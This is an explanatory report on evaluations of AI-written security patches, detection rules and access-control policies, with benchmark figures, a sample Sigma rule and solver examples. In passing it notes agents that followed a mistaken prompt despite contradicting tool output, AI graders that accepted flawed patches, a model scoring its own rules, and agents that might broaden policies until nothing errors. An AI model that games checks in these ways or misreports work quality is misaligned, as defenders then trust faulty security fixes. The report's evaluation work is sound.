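Correct advice added about 6 percentage points compared with no advice, while a plausible wrong fix took away about 17. 山下 reports that some agents ran tools whose output contradicted the prompt and followed the prompt anyway. Wrong advice is a particular risk when one model finds a flaw and another repairs it, because a mistaken diagnosis in the report can lead directly to a mistaken patch. A team unsure of the cause would probably do better to leave its guess out of the prompt.

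### The dispute over FLAWED

Many news reports left out that the flaws were complex. CyberScoop's headline, *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, omits this, although the article mentions it. The article also warns that 1Password did not test newer models such as Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Trail of Bits published a rebuttal in September. Wheeler summarizes its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix, and others forbade testing. The models also ran only at their default reasoning settings, although higher ones were available. Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task, but called this figure far too generous as a measure of repair.

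The 86% and 26.0% figures can both be right because, as PatchBench showed, blocking one exploit is a much easier test than repairing the flaw.

1Password replied that it had modeled plausible constraints on developers, including default settings, limits on cost and mistaken information. That is a reasonable way to find out what a hurried team would get, but a poor test of what the models can do at their best, and a ban on testing is especially hard to defend for that second purpose. The default settings may have mattered less, since a larger budget barely helped Codex in PatchBench, although a larger budget is not the same as a higher reasoning setting.

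Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. 1Password sells security products and launched its research group, Off-by-1 Labs, with this study. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet. Mierczuk and colleagues had used two patches from that program as a case study of what their own tool could have caught.

The blogger Davi Ottenheimer went further and accused 1Password of deliberate deception in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026). The post discloses no commercial ties. Ottenheimer objects that the tested models also graded the patches, and that their grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. He also objects that the study has no human baseline, so nobody can say whether 26.0% is low.

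Both complaints are sound, but the charge of deception is not convincing. Ottenheimer took the evidence of grading errors from the paper itself, and 1Password released all 6,480 patches for others to check. The errors Ottenheimer lists also made the AI-written patches look better than they were. For example, the graders accepted many Chrome patches that had moved the flaw to another part of the code.

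Ottenheimer quotes the August paper's success rate with correct guidance as 65.0%, while 1Password now gives 31%. The two figures may count different things. The difference matters for Trail of Bits' objection to the prompts, because the misleading prompts account for much of the poor result if correct guidance leads to clean fixes 65.0% of the time, but for little of it if the rate is 31%.

In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, security researcher Suha Sabi Hussain (2026) criticizes the FLAWED paper's scholarship. Hussain points out that the paper claims there is "very little prior work" but cites only 19 sources, mostly company blog posts, and omits Meta's AutoPatchBench. The paper also contains arithmetic errors and describes comments from three industry colleagues as peer review. Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits and says it was also the most recent former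 employer of all three FLAWED researchers. The criticisms are a reason to doubt how carefully the team worked, but they don't include or yield a better estimate.

1Password revised the paper and its web summary on October 26. The paper's title now limits the claim to "Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities," which addresses the complaint about overbroad headlines. The main figures are unchanged. In the revised summary, 1Password acknowledges feedback that the chosen constraints "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce" and proposes studying whether stronger verification would change the results. Hoodlet is not an author of the revision.

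The two versions also describe the team's prediction differently. In the August paper, the team predicted that the models would fail to fix the flaw, or add a new one, more than 30% of the time. In the revised summary, the team says it expected a success rate above 67%. The results fit the first prediction but contradict the second, so it is unclear whether they surprised the team.

### How well do people do?

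For a fair baseline, experienced developers would patch the same six flaws with the same information and a realistic deadline, and their patches would be judged by the same standard. The closest experiment so far is much smaller and easier. *Helpful or Harmful* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a pilot with eight PhD students and a plan for a study of 60 freelance developers.

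Each student repaired four short Python programs, two by hand and two with the help of GPT-4o mini, and had 20 minutes for each. The students could run a set of visible tests as often as they liked. When they submitted a patch, the researchers also ran hidden tests that tried other ways of attacking the same flaw. Each condition produced 16 submissions:

| Result | By hand | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
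| Passed the visible functional tests | 9 of 16 (56%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Passed all security tests, including the hidden ones | 7 of 16 (44%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Worked normally but failed a security test | 2 of 16 (12%) | 0 of 16 |
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The number of secure patches differed by only one submission, which is not statistically significant. The researchers had expected AI help to produce more patches that worked normally but left the program insecure. The pilot showed the opposite, but they still plan to test that expectation in the main study. Students who knew little about the underlying systems said they relied on the assistant and checked its output very little.

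The pilot shows that people also fail often when they have little time and experience. It doesn't show how a Linux kernel maintainer compares with Opus 4.8, because the students were not security specialists, each program fit in a single file, and GPT-4o mini is far weaker than the models in FLAWED.

Biolo and colleagues also cite a much larger 2025 comparison by Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, which covered more than 20,000 software issues. Llama 3.3, working without an agent's tools, introduced roughly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the human developers. Llama 3.3 is old by 2026 standards, and the tasks were general software issues, so the ratio probably overstates the gap for current agents repairing known flaws.

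Experienced maintainers make mistakes too, as two cases in the FLAWED paper show. The Linux developers' first fix for the kernel flaw, known as Copy Fail, contained an off-by-one error, which they corrected in the next change. The maintainers of the web server freenginx rejected a patch from Trail of Bits in favor of their own, which allowed a client to crash the server.

flyingpenguin calls this a human success rate of "zero for two." That isn't a usable baseline, because two fixes are far too few and these two are known only because somebody found the mistakes. The survey estimate that about 12% of security patches are defective rests on broader evidence. But it covers patches in general, and people probably make more mistakes on fixes as complicated as the six in FLAWED.

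The maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error, and 248 of the 783 AI-written patches for that flaw (32%) made the same error. The rest avoided it, although many of them may have failed for other reasons. 1Password had used the faulty first fix as its reference for a correct patch, and the graders missed the error in all but 24 cases.

### Results from real projects

In real projects, maintainers waiting for a slow patch know that the flaw is open and can warn users or limit the damage in other ways, but after a bad patch they mark the flaw as fixed and stop working on it. Published figures from the large AI security programs mostly measure how quickly flaws are patched, rather than how well.

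Project Glasswing has the largest backlog. In an update on May 22, 2026, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 vulnerabilities in open-source software, including 6,202 of high or critical severity. Anthropic's public dashboard for the same day listed 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to 281 projects (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). To Anthropic's knowledge, the projects had patched 97 of them.

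Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it "weird" that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. So few were patched partly because the program was only 45 days old and Anthropic had reported just 7% of the estimated total. Anthropic also blames a shortage of people to handle the reports. The 97 patches are evidence of slow patching but provide little evidence about AI-written patches, because the count doesn't separate them from patches people wrote.

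Patch the Planet sends patches along with its reports. During Patch the Planet's first week, in June, Trail of Bits submitted 64 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Maintainers had accepted 37 by the time the firm published its results, and many of the others were still under discussion. The firm also filed 51 public bug reports, 19 of which had led to a fix. These totals leave out most of the flaws it reported privately.

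The 37 accepted changes include new tests, automated security scans and features that maintainers had long wanted, so they can't be counted as 37 successful security patches. Trail of Bits wrote that its best contributions were arguably "not even bug or security fixes." Acceptance also shows only that a maintainer approved of a change.

One case from that week shows that patching can be fast. Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web programs. The maintainers wrote all eight fixes themselves and added them to the code within hours.

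GitHub and its parent company Microsoft put more human work into each report. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the steps. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a solution before contacting the maintainers. The manual checks took about two days per project.

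By November 15, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of those fixes had reached an official release. The other 41 did not yet protect people who install only released versions. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program and one of the six projects, said just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 to 60 minutes.

The programs' figures for reported flaws compare as follows:

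| Program | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, open-source projects, by May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Patch the Planet, public reports, first week | 51 | 19 | 37% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot, by November 15 | 99 | 55 | 56% |

The GitHub and Microsoft pilot had the highest share even though it sent the most reports per project, about 17 compared with 6 in Glasswing. That fits the idea that checked reports with a proposed solution are easier to act on. But the maintainers in the three programs had different amounts of time, and all six projects in the pilot had received money from a GitHub security fund.

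None of these figures include how many patches later proved faulty. To estimate how often AI-written patches fail in practice, the programs would have to record who or what wrote each patch and recheck it some months later.

Until then, the value of patching faster is hard to judge. Suppose maintainers receive 100 valid reports of complex flaws. At the Glasswing rate, they would patch 6 within the first weeks and know that 94 were still open. If they instead accepted an AI-written patch for every report without reviewing it, and the FLAWED results held, the patches would close about 46 flaws, but 20 of those patches would also change the program's behavior. The other 54 would leave the flaw open, add a new one, or both. Fewer flaws would remain, but the maintainers would have marked all 100 as fixed, and attackers could learn where to look from each public patch.

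## How good are AI-written detection rules?

AI models can write detection rules that security software accepts, but those rules may still miss attacks or raise so many false alarms that real alerts get overlooked. In a 2025 test on real email, alerts from AI-written rules were correct about as often as those from human-written rules, but the AI-written rules caught less than a quarter as many malicious messages. Several later studies measure how closely an AI-written rule resembles a human-written one, which is weak evidence of what the rule would catch.

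### From a threat report to a rule

A detection rule usually starts from a threat report, in which investigators describe an attack, or from a sample such as a malicious file or email. Suppose a report describes intruders who removed Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software, by typing a command. The rule's writer first works out where the command leaves a trace, which in this case is the Windows log of started programs. The writer then chooses which fields of the log to examine and what text to look for, adds exceptions for known harmless cases, and tries the rule on old logs. This shortened rule follows an example from Cai, Qiu and colleagues, in *From Texts to Rules*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference:

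```
title: Removal of Windows Defender
logsource:
  product: windows
  category: process_creation
detection:
  program:
    Image|endswith: '\powershell.exe'
  action:
    CommandLine|contains:
      - 'Uninstall-WindowsFeature'
      - 'Remove-WindowsFeature'
  target:
    CommandLine|contains: 'Windows-Defender'
  condition: program and action and target
```

The rule raises an alert when a log entry matches all three parts. The two commands under `action` do the same thing, so a rule that listed only the report's command would miss an attacker who used the other one.

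This rule is written in Sigma, a common format for log rules. Software translates Sigma rules into the query languages of Splunk, Elastic and other systems that companies use to collect and search logs. YARA rules look for text or sequences of bytes in files. Snort and Suricata are programs that watch network traffic. Each of their rules has a header that gives the protocol, addresses and ports, and options that describe what the traffic must contain and where.

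Threat reports are much more useful for writing detection rules in some formats than in others. Cai and colleagues analyzed 1,239 open-source YARA rules and found only two for which the corresponding report contained every detail the rule needed. A YARA rule often depends on bytes from the malicious file itself, which reports rarely include, so a model that has only the report would have to guess them. Snort rules often rely on network addresses, which attackers can change quickly. But more than 94% of the reports in the researchers' collection included complete typed commands, which Sigma rules can match.

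A usable rule must have valid syntax, refer to fields that exist in the chosen log, and match the behavior it is meant to detect without raising too many false positives. *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) gives an example of a rule that fails only on false positives. The task was to detect attackers who use the download tool curl to read local files. The human-written rule requires that the program be curl and that the command contain `file:///`, which begins the address of a local file. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss:20b left out the first condition. Its rule is valid, uses the right field and catches the attack, but it would also raise an alert when a browser starts with the address of a saved web page in its command.

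### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a small false-positive rate can make a rule useless, because almost everything in a company's logs is harmless. Suppose a company records 10 million events a day, 10 of which belong to an attack. A rule detects 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

```
true alerts:    0.99  × 10         ≈ 10
false alerts:   0.001 × 9,999,990  ≈ 10,000
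```

Only about one alert in a thousand is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, checking the false ones takes 833 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 100 people. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change anything, but lowering the false-positive rate to one in a million would leave about 10 false alerts a day, which one person could check in an hour.

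On a test set of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless events, the same rule would raise 990 true alerts and one false one. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, would be 99.9%, compared with 0.1% in the company's logs. High precision on a benchmark therefore means little unless attacks are about as rare in the benchmark as in practice.

Rules that scan files face the same problem. According to *AutoPYara* (2026), a paper on generating YARA rules automatically, a rule is practical only if its false-positive rate is as close to zero as possible.

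### Tests on labeled email and malware

The most direct comparison with human-written rules comes from Sublime Security, an email security company that tested its own product. ADÉ (Autonomous Detection Engineer) is an agent that writes rules to detect malicious email. It examines a message, looks up existing rules for similar threats and drafts a new one. It then checks the syntax, tries the draft on the original message and searches past email for other matches. Other agents review the results, and ADÉ revises the rule until it works well enough to go to a human reviewer.

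In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025), the company's researchers removed one human-written rule at a time from ADÉ's knowledge base. They gave ADÉ a single malicious email that the missing rule would have caught and asked it to write a replacement. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails that had reached Sublime for analysis over 14 days, and labeled the relevant ones by hand. The paper lists 18 human rules but gives results for only 11. These are five of the 11, with the totals:

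| What the rule should catch | Human rule: true / false alerts | AI rule: true / false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 / 1 | 35 / 0 |
| PDF asking the victim to phone a scammer | 756 / 9 | 31 / 0 |
| Fake voicemail notice | 304 / 40 | 6 / 0 |
| Fake photo share | 231 / 9 | 202 / 0 |
| Impersonation of the company Coinbase | 33 / 2 | 116 / 16 |
| All 11 rules | 3,345 / 66 | 740 / 16 |

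Precision was almost the same, at 98.1% for the human rules and 97.9% for the AI rules. But the AI rules raised only 22% as many true alerts in total. Most of the shortfall comes from the first two rules in the table. The median AI rule raised 70% as many true alerts as its human counterpart, and the AI rule for Coinbase raised more than three times as many. So ADÉ can write a broad rule from one email, but it doesn't do so reliably.

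Bertiger and colleagues point out that people had an advantage in this comparison because they could look at a large collection of messages while writing their rules. ADÉ may also have had an advantage. Sublime publishes its rules, so the underlying model could have been trained on a rule even though the researchers removed it from the knowledge base. The precision would also probably be lower in an ordinary inbox, where a smaller share of messages is malicious than among those submitted for analysis.

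The researchers used three metrics, for accuracy, robustness and cost. The accuracy score averages two shares, where a unique true alert is one for a malicious email that none of Sublime's other rules caught:

```
score = ½ × (true alerts / all alerts + unique true alerts / all alerts)
```

The score gives extra credit for unique alerts, which makes sense because a rule that repeats what other rules catch adds little. But both parts of the score are proportions, so it doesn't penalize a rule for catching very few emails. For fake voicemail notices, the human-written rule scores 0.826 with 304 true alerts, while the AI-written rule scores 0.917 with only 6. Across the 11 rules, the average scores are close, at 0.86 for people and 0.83 for ADÉ, and don't show how much more the human-written rules caught.

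The robustness metric estimates how easily an attacker could get around a rule. A rule scores worse for matching fixed text, such as a web domain, which an attacker can replace, and better for using behavior, such as whether the sender is new to the recipient. The human and AI rules were equally brittle on average, scoring about 69 on a scale where 100 is worst. The researchers calculated this from the text of the rules and did not test them against altered attacks, which they leave for future work. Cost is the easiest of the three metrics to interpret. ADÉ needed one to three attempts to produce valid syntax and spent between $1.51 and $5.13 per rule.

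In a larger test, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026, *Trident*) gave Gemini 3 Pro reports of what 4,307 malicious Windows programs did in a sandbox, an isolated test computer. Gemini wrote 13,998 rules. The researchers kept the 8,648 that ran properly, matched the program they came from and flagged none of 7,006 harmless programs. One discarded rule flagged programs that changed the computer's internet proxy settings, which 158 of the harmless programs (2.3%) also did.

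The researchers then tested the rules on programs that first appeared in later months:

| Detector | Malware caught | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written rules | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Conventional machine-learning classifier | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Both combined with Gemini's own verdict | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The rules were selected because they flagged no harmless programs in one dataset, but they flagged 1.6% of the harmless programs in a later, held-out test. Suppose a company scans 100,000 programs, 100 of them malicious. The rules alone would raise about 94 true alerts and 1,600 false ones, while the combined system would raise about 96 true alerts and 30 false ones. AI-written rules were therefore valuable as part of a system but raised far too many false alerts to be used alone.

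The malware in this test dates from 2019 and 2020, so it may have been in Gemini's training data. To check, Saul and colleagues repeated the experiment with malware from 2026, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose training data ends in January 2025. The new rules caught 93.9% of 589 held-out samples, which makes memorization an unlikely explanation for the detection rate. The researchers could not collect new harmless programs, so the false-positive rate is still based on the old ones. Most of the malware that the rules missed had left little activity in the sandbox report, often because it crashed or hid its behavior after detecting the sandbox. The study did not compare the rules with human-written ones.

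### Tests against reproduced attacks

Labeled collections of email and malware exist, but few companies publish logs of real break-ins, so researchers attack their own systems and record what happens.

Microsoft's benchmark *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents write detection rules for attacks on Linux computers, a Kubernetes service (which runs software in isolated containers) and the Azure cloud. The agent gets a short description of what to detect, a library of 37 threat reports, and one to three days of logs that mix the attack with ordinary activity. It has to find the right report, explore the logs, and write a Sigma rule and a working search query. The researchers tested 16 model configurations on 50 tasks.

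The final rule and query count for 65% of the score. The other 35% is for intermediate steps, such as finding the right report, choosing the right logs and running at least two successful queries. The ranking depends partly on this choice:

| Model | Total score | Intermediate steps (maximum 0.35) | Rule and query (maximum 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.637 | 0.266 | 0.372 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.287 | 0.337 |
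| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.278 | 0.310 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 0.572 | 0.226 | 0.346 |

GPT-5.2 scored lower overall than Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 but slightly higher on the rule and query. These differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty, so they are a poor basis for a security team to choose between the three models. Even Opus 4.6 earned only 57% of the points available for the rule and query.

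The 57% score is not a detection rate, because Chakraborty and colleagues scored the query by checking whether the log entries it returned matched reference patterns, and had another model, GPT-5 Mini, grade the Sigma rule's syntax and specificity. Security researchers reviewed a sample of the grades and found them reasonable, but the paper gives no agreement rate. The benchmark cannot measure how many false alerts a rule would raise in a large company over several months, and it has no human baseline.

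Models did worst on the cloud tasks, with an average total score of 0.282, compared with 0.517 for Kubernetes and 0.585 for Linux. All eight cloud tasks involved multi-step attacks that left traces in different logs, while many Linux tasks involved a single command. The low score may therefore be due as much to the length of the attacks as to the cloud itself. In either case, success on single commands is a poor guide to how well a model detects a long intrusion.

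Chakraborty and colleagues also removed the tools for finding and reading the threat reports. Total scores for five models fell by 0.08 to 0.15, and the researchers concluded that the reports are essential for good rules. But part of that drop was automatic, because an agent without reports gets no points for finding the right one. The score for the rule and query, rescaled to 0–1, fell by only 0.01 to 0.07. One likely reason is that the task description already included much of what the agent should look for.

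Cai and colleagues tested their own system, SIGMERGE, more directly. It extracts typed commands from a threat report, adds background knowledge about the attack technique, and uses a small, specially trained model to write a Sigma rule. The researchers took ten published reports and repeated the attacks on a Windows computer. All ten rules were valid. Nine of the ten commands ran as described, and the other failed because it depended on a particular server setup. The rules detected eight of the nine attacks that ran and missed one because that rule's conditions were too strict.

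The researchers then ran 200 variations of the same attacks, with different wording or settings but the same effect. The rules missed 24 of them (12%). They also flagged 43 of 600 harmless commands (7.2%), which the researchers had chosen because they were easy to confuse with attacks. The rate on ordinary logs, where 7.2% would be disastrous, should be much lower, but the experiment doesn't show how much lower. An attacker who uses AI to search for variations that a rule misses would be a harder test than a fixed list of 200.

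### Comparing AI rules with human rules

Running attacks takes time, so many evaluations compare an AI-written rule with a human-written one for the same behavior. In the largest part of their evaluation, Cai and colleagues used 153 human-written Sigma rules that were not in SIGMERGE's training data. Their strictest measure is the number of field-and-value pairs the two rules share, divided by the number of distinct pairs across both. SIGMERGE scored 60.9%. The best general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3 with 20 example rules in its prompt, scored 15.0%. Without examples, GPT-5.1 scored 2.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 2.1%.

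The general-purpose models' rules may have been useful despite their low scores. The Windows Defender rule above has three pairs, for `program`, `action` and `target`. Suppose one AI-written rule copies it but leaves out the backslash before `powershell.exe`, and another copies it but misspells `Windows-Defender`. Each copy shares two pairs with the original, out of four different pairs between them, so each scores 50%. But the first would still catch the attack, while the second would catch nothing. Cai and colleagues ran only SIGMERGE's rules against live attacks, so nobody knows whether the general-purpose models' rules would have detected fewer of them.

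The human-written rule may also be a poor standard. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026), a study of open-source YARA rules, warns that even widely shared rules may contain syntax errors, faulty logic or overly broad conditions. An AI-written rule scored on how closely it matches such a rule loses points for correcting its flaws.

Another approach is to check which ATT&CK techniques a set of rules covers. ATT&CK is a public catalog of attacker behavior from the nonprofit MITRE. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure, among others, and presents a system called AUTOSIGMA. The system splits the attack in a threat report into steps and fills gaps in the report from public databases. For each step, it uses the most similar existing Sigma rule as a template. One model then writes the new rule, and a second criticizes it until the rule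 is valid and fits the report.

Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues tested AUTOSIGMA on security blogs and on reports about three state-linked hacking groups. They report that it outperformed other systems in validity, relevance, coverage of ATT&CK techniques and tolerance of poor reports. These qualities are useful in a first draft, but a rule can have all of them and still catch nothing. The misspelled Windows Defender rule, for example, is valid, relevant to the report and covers the right technique.

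A third approach is to have a model judge the rules. Davaslioglu and Kompella collected 3,635 public Sigma rules and used most of them to train small models that can run without an internet connection. They kept every training example derived from a given rule on the same side of the split between training and test data, which prevents a common form of leakage. They then gave each model 188 held-out tasks and had a judge model compare its rules with the human-written ones:

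| Model | Syntax (0 to 10) | Judge's overall score (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma-Hunter, based on Mistral 7B | 9.29 | 8.17 |
| gpt-oss:20b | 9.08 | 7.88 |
| Llama 4 | 9.09 | 7.36 |
| Mistral without the extra training | 3.84 | 4.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.02 | 3.83 |

The extra training clearly helped, since the same small model improved from 4.61 to 8.17. Its lead over gpt-oss:20b is much less certain, because it is only 0.29 points and gpt-oss:20b graded all the rules, including its own. If the grading favored gpt-oss:20b's rules, the true lead would be larger, but the study cannot show whether that happened. In the curl example, gpt-oss:20b gave its own rule only 5 out of 10.

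The scores for Qwen3 4B are a stronger reason for doubt. The model rarely produced anything recognizable as a Sigma rule, but the judge gave it an average of 3.83. That average covers only the answers the judge managed to grade, and a security team could have used almost none of them.

The tasks were also easier than writing a rule from a threat report. Each prompt included hints from the human-written rule, such as the names of its fields, some of the values to look for and how its conditions combine. The results show how well a model can complete a rule after an analyst has done much of the analysis. Davaslioglu and Kompella say the scores are useful for comparing models but cannot replace validation by human experts.

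### What experts found in AI-written network rules

Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Syntax*, had experts judge AI-written rules for Snort. The researchers first asked 27 open models to write rules for several computer networks, giving them the layout of each network and the known vulnerabilities on its devices. Snort accepted 1,863 (65%) of the 2,871 rules the models produced. The best large models reached 85% to 87%, but usually needed help. More than half of the valid rules at first contained an error that the model fixed only after seeing Snort's error message.

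Giving the models a PoC for each vulnerability raised the share of rules with valid syntax from 67% to 75%. However, the share that named an address or vulnerability absent from the material also rose, from 3% to 13%, which a syntax check alone would have missed. Some models apparently copied example addresses from the PoC into the rule.

For the human review, the researchers used rules from DeepSeek-R1 70B, an older open model, and removed those with obvious inventions. Ten experts saw each rule with a description of the network and its vulnerabilities, decided whether it was correct, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Only 37.5% of the judgments were that the rule was correct. Each expert appears to have judged four rules, so this would be 15 of 40 judgments. This result does not establish a failure rate for AI-written rules in general.

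Experts found several kinds of errors in the AI-written rules. One rule watched port 22 for attacks on a program that uses port 2222. Another looked for Windows file-sharing traffic, but its alert message reported password guessing against SSH, a remote login service. A third specified the network protocol UDP for an old version of Windows file sharing that uses TCP. Some rules had the wrong traffic direction or lacked the option Snort needs to count repeated attempts. Snort can load a rule with a wrong port or direction without reporting an error, because the syntax is correct.

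The experts most often criticized the rules for being too general. One rule looked for a short sequence of bytes without checking the type of message or where in the message the bytes appeared, and an expert warned that ordinary file transfers could trigger it. This fits the researchers' finding that most AI-written rules contained only three to five options and relied on simple text matching. When the experts rejected a rule, they rated the effort needed to fix it at 4.25 on average, on a scale of 1 to 5. One wrote that a rule engineer would have to research the vulnerability "from the ground up" before fixing the rule.

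Confidence fell as the networks became more complicated. In the smallest network, with five computers, 70% of the experts called the rule wrong, and their average confidence was 4.0. In the final scenario, 60% called the rule correct, with an average confidence of 3.3. Di Filippo and colleagues think that experts struggled to examine rules in depth when they had more information. That is plausible, and it would be worrying because real company networks are much larger than the biggest test, which had 18 computers. But each scenario had only one rule, so the last rule may have been better.

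The researchers also conclude that experience is critical. The four experts with at least three years' experience rejected 11 of their 16 rules (69%), with an average confidence of 4. If there were 40 judgments in all, the other six experts rejected 14 of 24 (58%). In such a small group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The experts judged the rules by reading them, so the study doesn't show how many would have caught an attack in real traffic. A rule that looks too general might work well on a quiet network, and one that looks correct might never match. One expert with more than ten years' experience asked for a tool that would run each rule on recorded attack traffic. The group gave a trust rating of 2 out of 5 to a system that deploys its own rules without human approval.

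## How good are AI-written security policies?

Leading AI models almost always write policies that the software accepts, but those policies often allow the wrong requests. In a September 2026 test, only about a third of the policies from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 passed every check, and the mistakes more often gave people too much access than too little. A program called a solver can use logic to find such mistakes without trying requests one by one. But it needs a correct formal statement of what the policy should allow, and an AI model often writes that statement too. There is less evidence about policies than about patches and detection rules, and much of it comes from one research group at the Stevens Institute of Technology.

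### Policies that allow too much

Companies write machine-enforced policies in several languages. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has its own language for controlling access to its cloud. Many kinds of applications can use Rego or Cedar, which AWS released as open source. In both Cedar and the AWS language, a rule that forbids a request overrides one that permits it.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give an example of a mistake that is easy to miss. A company lets finance managers pay invoices during business hours. Somebody must approve the invoice first, unless the manager is on the company's network. These two rules, shortened here, look right:

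```
permit   finance manager: pay invoice
         when business hours and invoice approved

permit   finance manager: pay invoice
         when on company network
```

The exception should waive only the approval. But the rule for the company network doesn't mention business hours, so a manager in the office can pay any invoice at three in the morning. Adding a rule that forbids all payments outside business hours would fix this.

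People complain when a policy blocks their work, like the locked-out auditor in the payroll example or a manager who can't pay an invoice. But a policy that allows too much draws no complaints and still passes tests based on normal work. The mistake shows only when someone, possibly an attacker, tries a request that the policy should refuse. An agent that revises a policy until the application works could easily make it too broad, because a policy that allows everything never causes an error.

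People also grant too much access. In 2023, Microsoft researchers who wanted to share one dataset attached an overly broad access token to the download link and exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data, as *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

Reading a policy is an unreliable way to check it. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to cloud policies. On the hardest part of the task, people were 39% accurate when they read the raw policy and 93% accurate with a tool that summarized which requests the policy allowed.

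### How a solver checks a policy

A solver treats a policy as a set of allowed requests and compares it with the set that the organization intended. Take a storage folder with two users, Ana and Ben, and two actions, reading and deleting. Ana should have full control and Ben should only read, but an AI model gives both of them every action:

```
intended     allow   user: Ana        action: *      resource: /reports
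             allow   user: Ben        action: read   resource: /reports

AI-written   allow   user: Ana, Ben   action: *      resource: /reports
```

The checking software turns each policy into a formula that is true for the requests it allows and false for all others:

```
intended   =  user is Ana, or (user is Ben and action is read)
written    =  user is Ana, or user is Ben
```

The solver then looks for a request that makes `written` true and `intended` false. The user can't be Ana, because `intended` is true for everything Ana does, so it must be Ben. The action can't be reading, because `intended` is also true when Ben reads. The only action left is deleting, so the solver returns the counterexample "Ben deletes /reports."

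Next, the solver searches in the other direction, for a request that makes `intended` true and `written` false. There is none, so the policy doesn't block anything it should allow. The two searches together have four possible results:

| Finds extra access | Finds missing access | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The policies allow exactly the same requests |
| Yes | No | The new policy allows too much |
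| No | Yes | The new policy allows too little |
| Yes | Yes | The new policy is wrong in both directions |

If someone limits Ben to reading, neither search finds anything, which proves that the two policies agree on every possible request.

A person could check the four requests in this example by hand, but real policies contain wildcards and conditions, so the number of possible requests can be unlimited. The solver analyzes the conditions themselves, whereas testing a patch by running it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The solver's analysis is possible because policy languages are much simpler than programming languages. Cedar's designers deliberately limited what the language can express so that a solver could complete this analysis.

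Amazon has used this approach for years. In 2018, its engineers described Zelkova, a tool used within AWS that translates access policies into formulas for a solver. Cedar comes with an open-source tool of the same kind.

A security team rarely has a complete intended policy to compare with, but it can state the minimum and maximum access a policy should allow. For the payment policy, the minimum might be that managers can pay approved invoices during business hours, and the maximum that nobody can pay outside those hours. The solver checks each limit separately, and checking the maximum would have exposed the faulty network rule.

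### How many AI-written policies are correct

An early study, *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025), used a solver to grade policies that GPT-4 wrote from descriptions of 47 AWS policies. When the descriptions were loose, GPT-4's policies were valid but usually too broad, and most of them allowed some requests they should have denied and denied others they should have allowed. GPT-4 did much better when an engineer wrote the requirements in a strict notation, but doing that is much of the work of writing a policy.

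Zhou and colleagues tested much newer models on 375 scenarios. Each model received a written requirement and a schema, which lists the users, resources and actions that a policy may mention. It wrote one Cedar policy without feedback, which a solver compared with a set of minimum and maximum limits, typically seven or eight checks per scenario. The researchers also trained two small open models on about 5,400 similar scenarios:

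| Model | Valid policies | Passed every check | Failed checks for too much access | Failed checks for too little access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% | 35.7% | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% | 39.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 99.2% | 46.9% | 25.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | 99.7% | 48.0% | 23.2% | 14.8% |

All four models failed checks for too much access more often than checks for too little. Opus 5 had the widest gap, failing the checks for too much access more than three times as often. Its policies passed 73% of all individual checks, but a single failed check can mean an outsider gets in.

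The trained models had an advantage because their training and test scenarios came from the same 44 subject areas and the same generator. In a separate experiment, the smaller Qwen model solved 8% of the scenarios for one fictional organization before training on 1,024 examples from that organization, and 95% afterward. Much of the difficulty may therefore be learning what a particular organization means by its rules.

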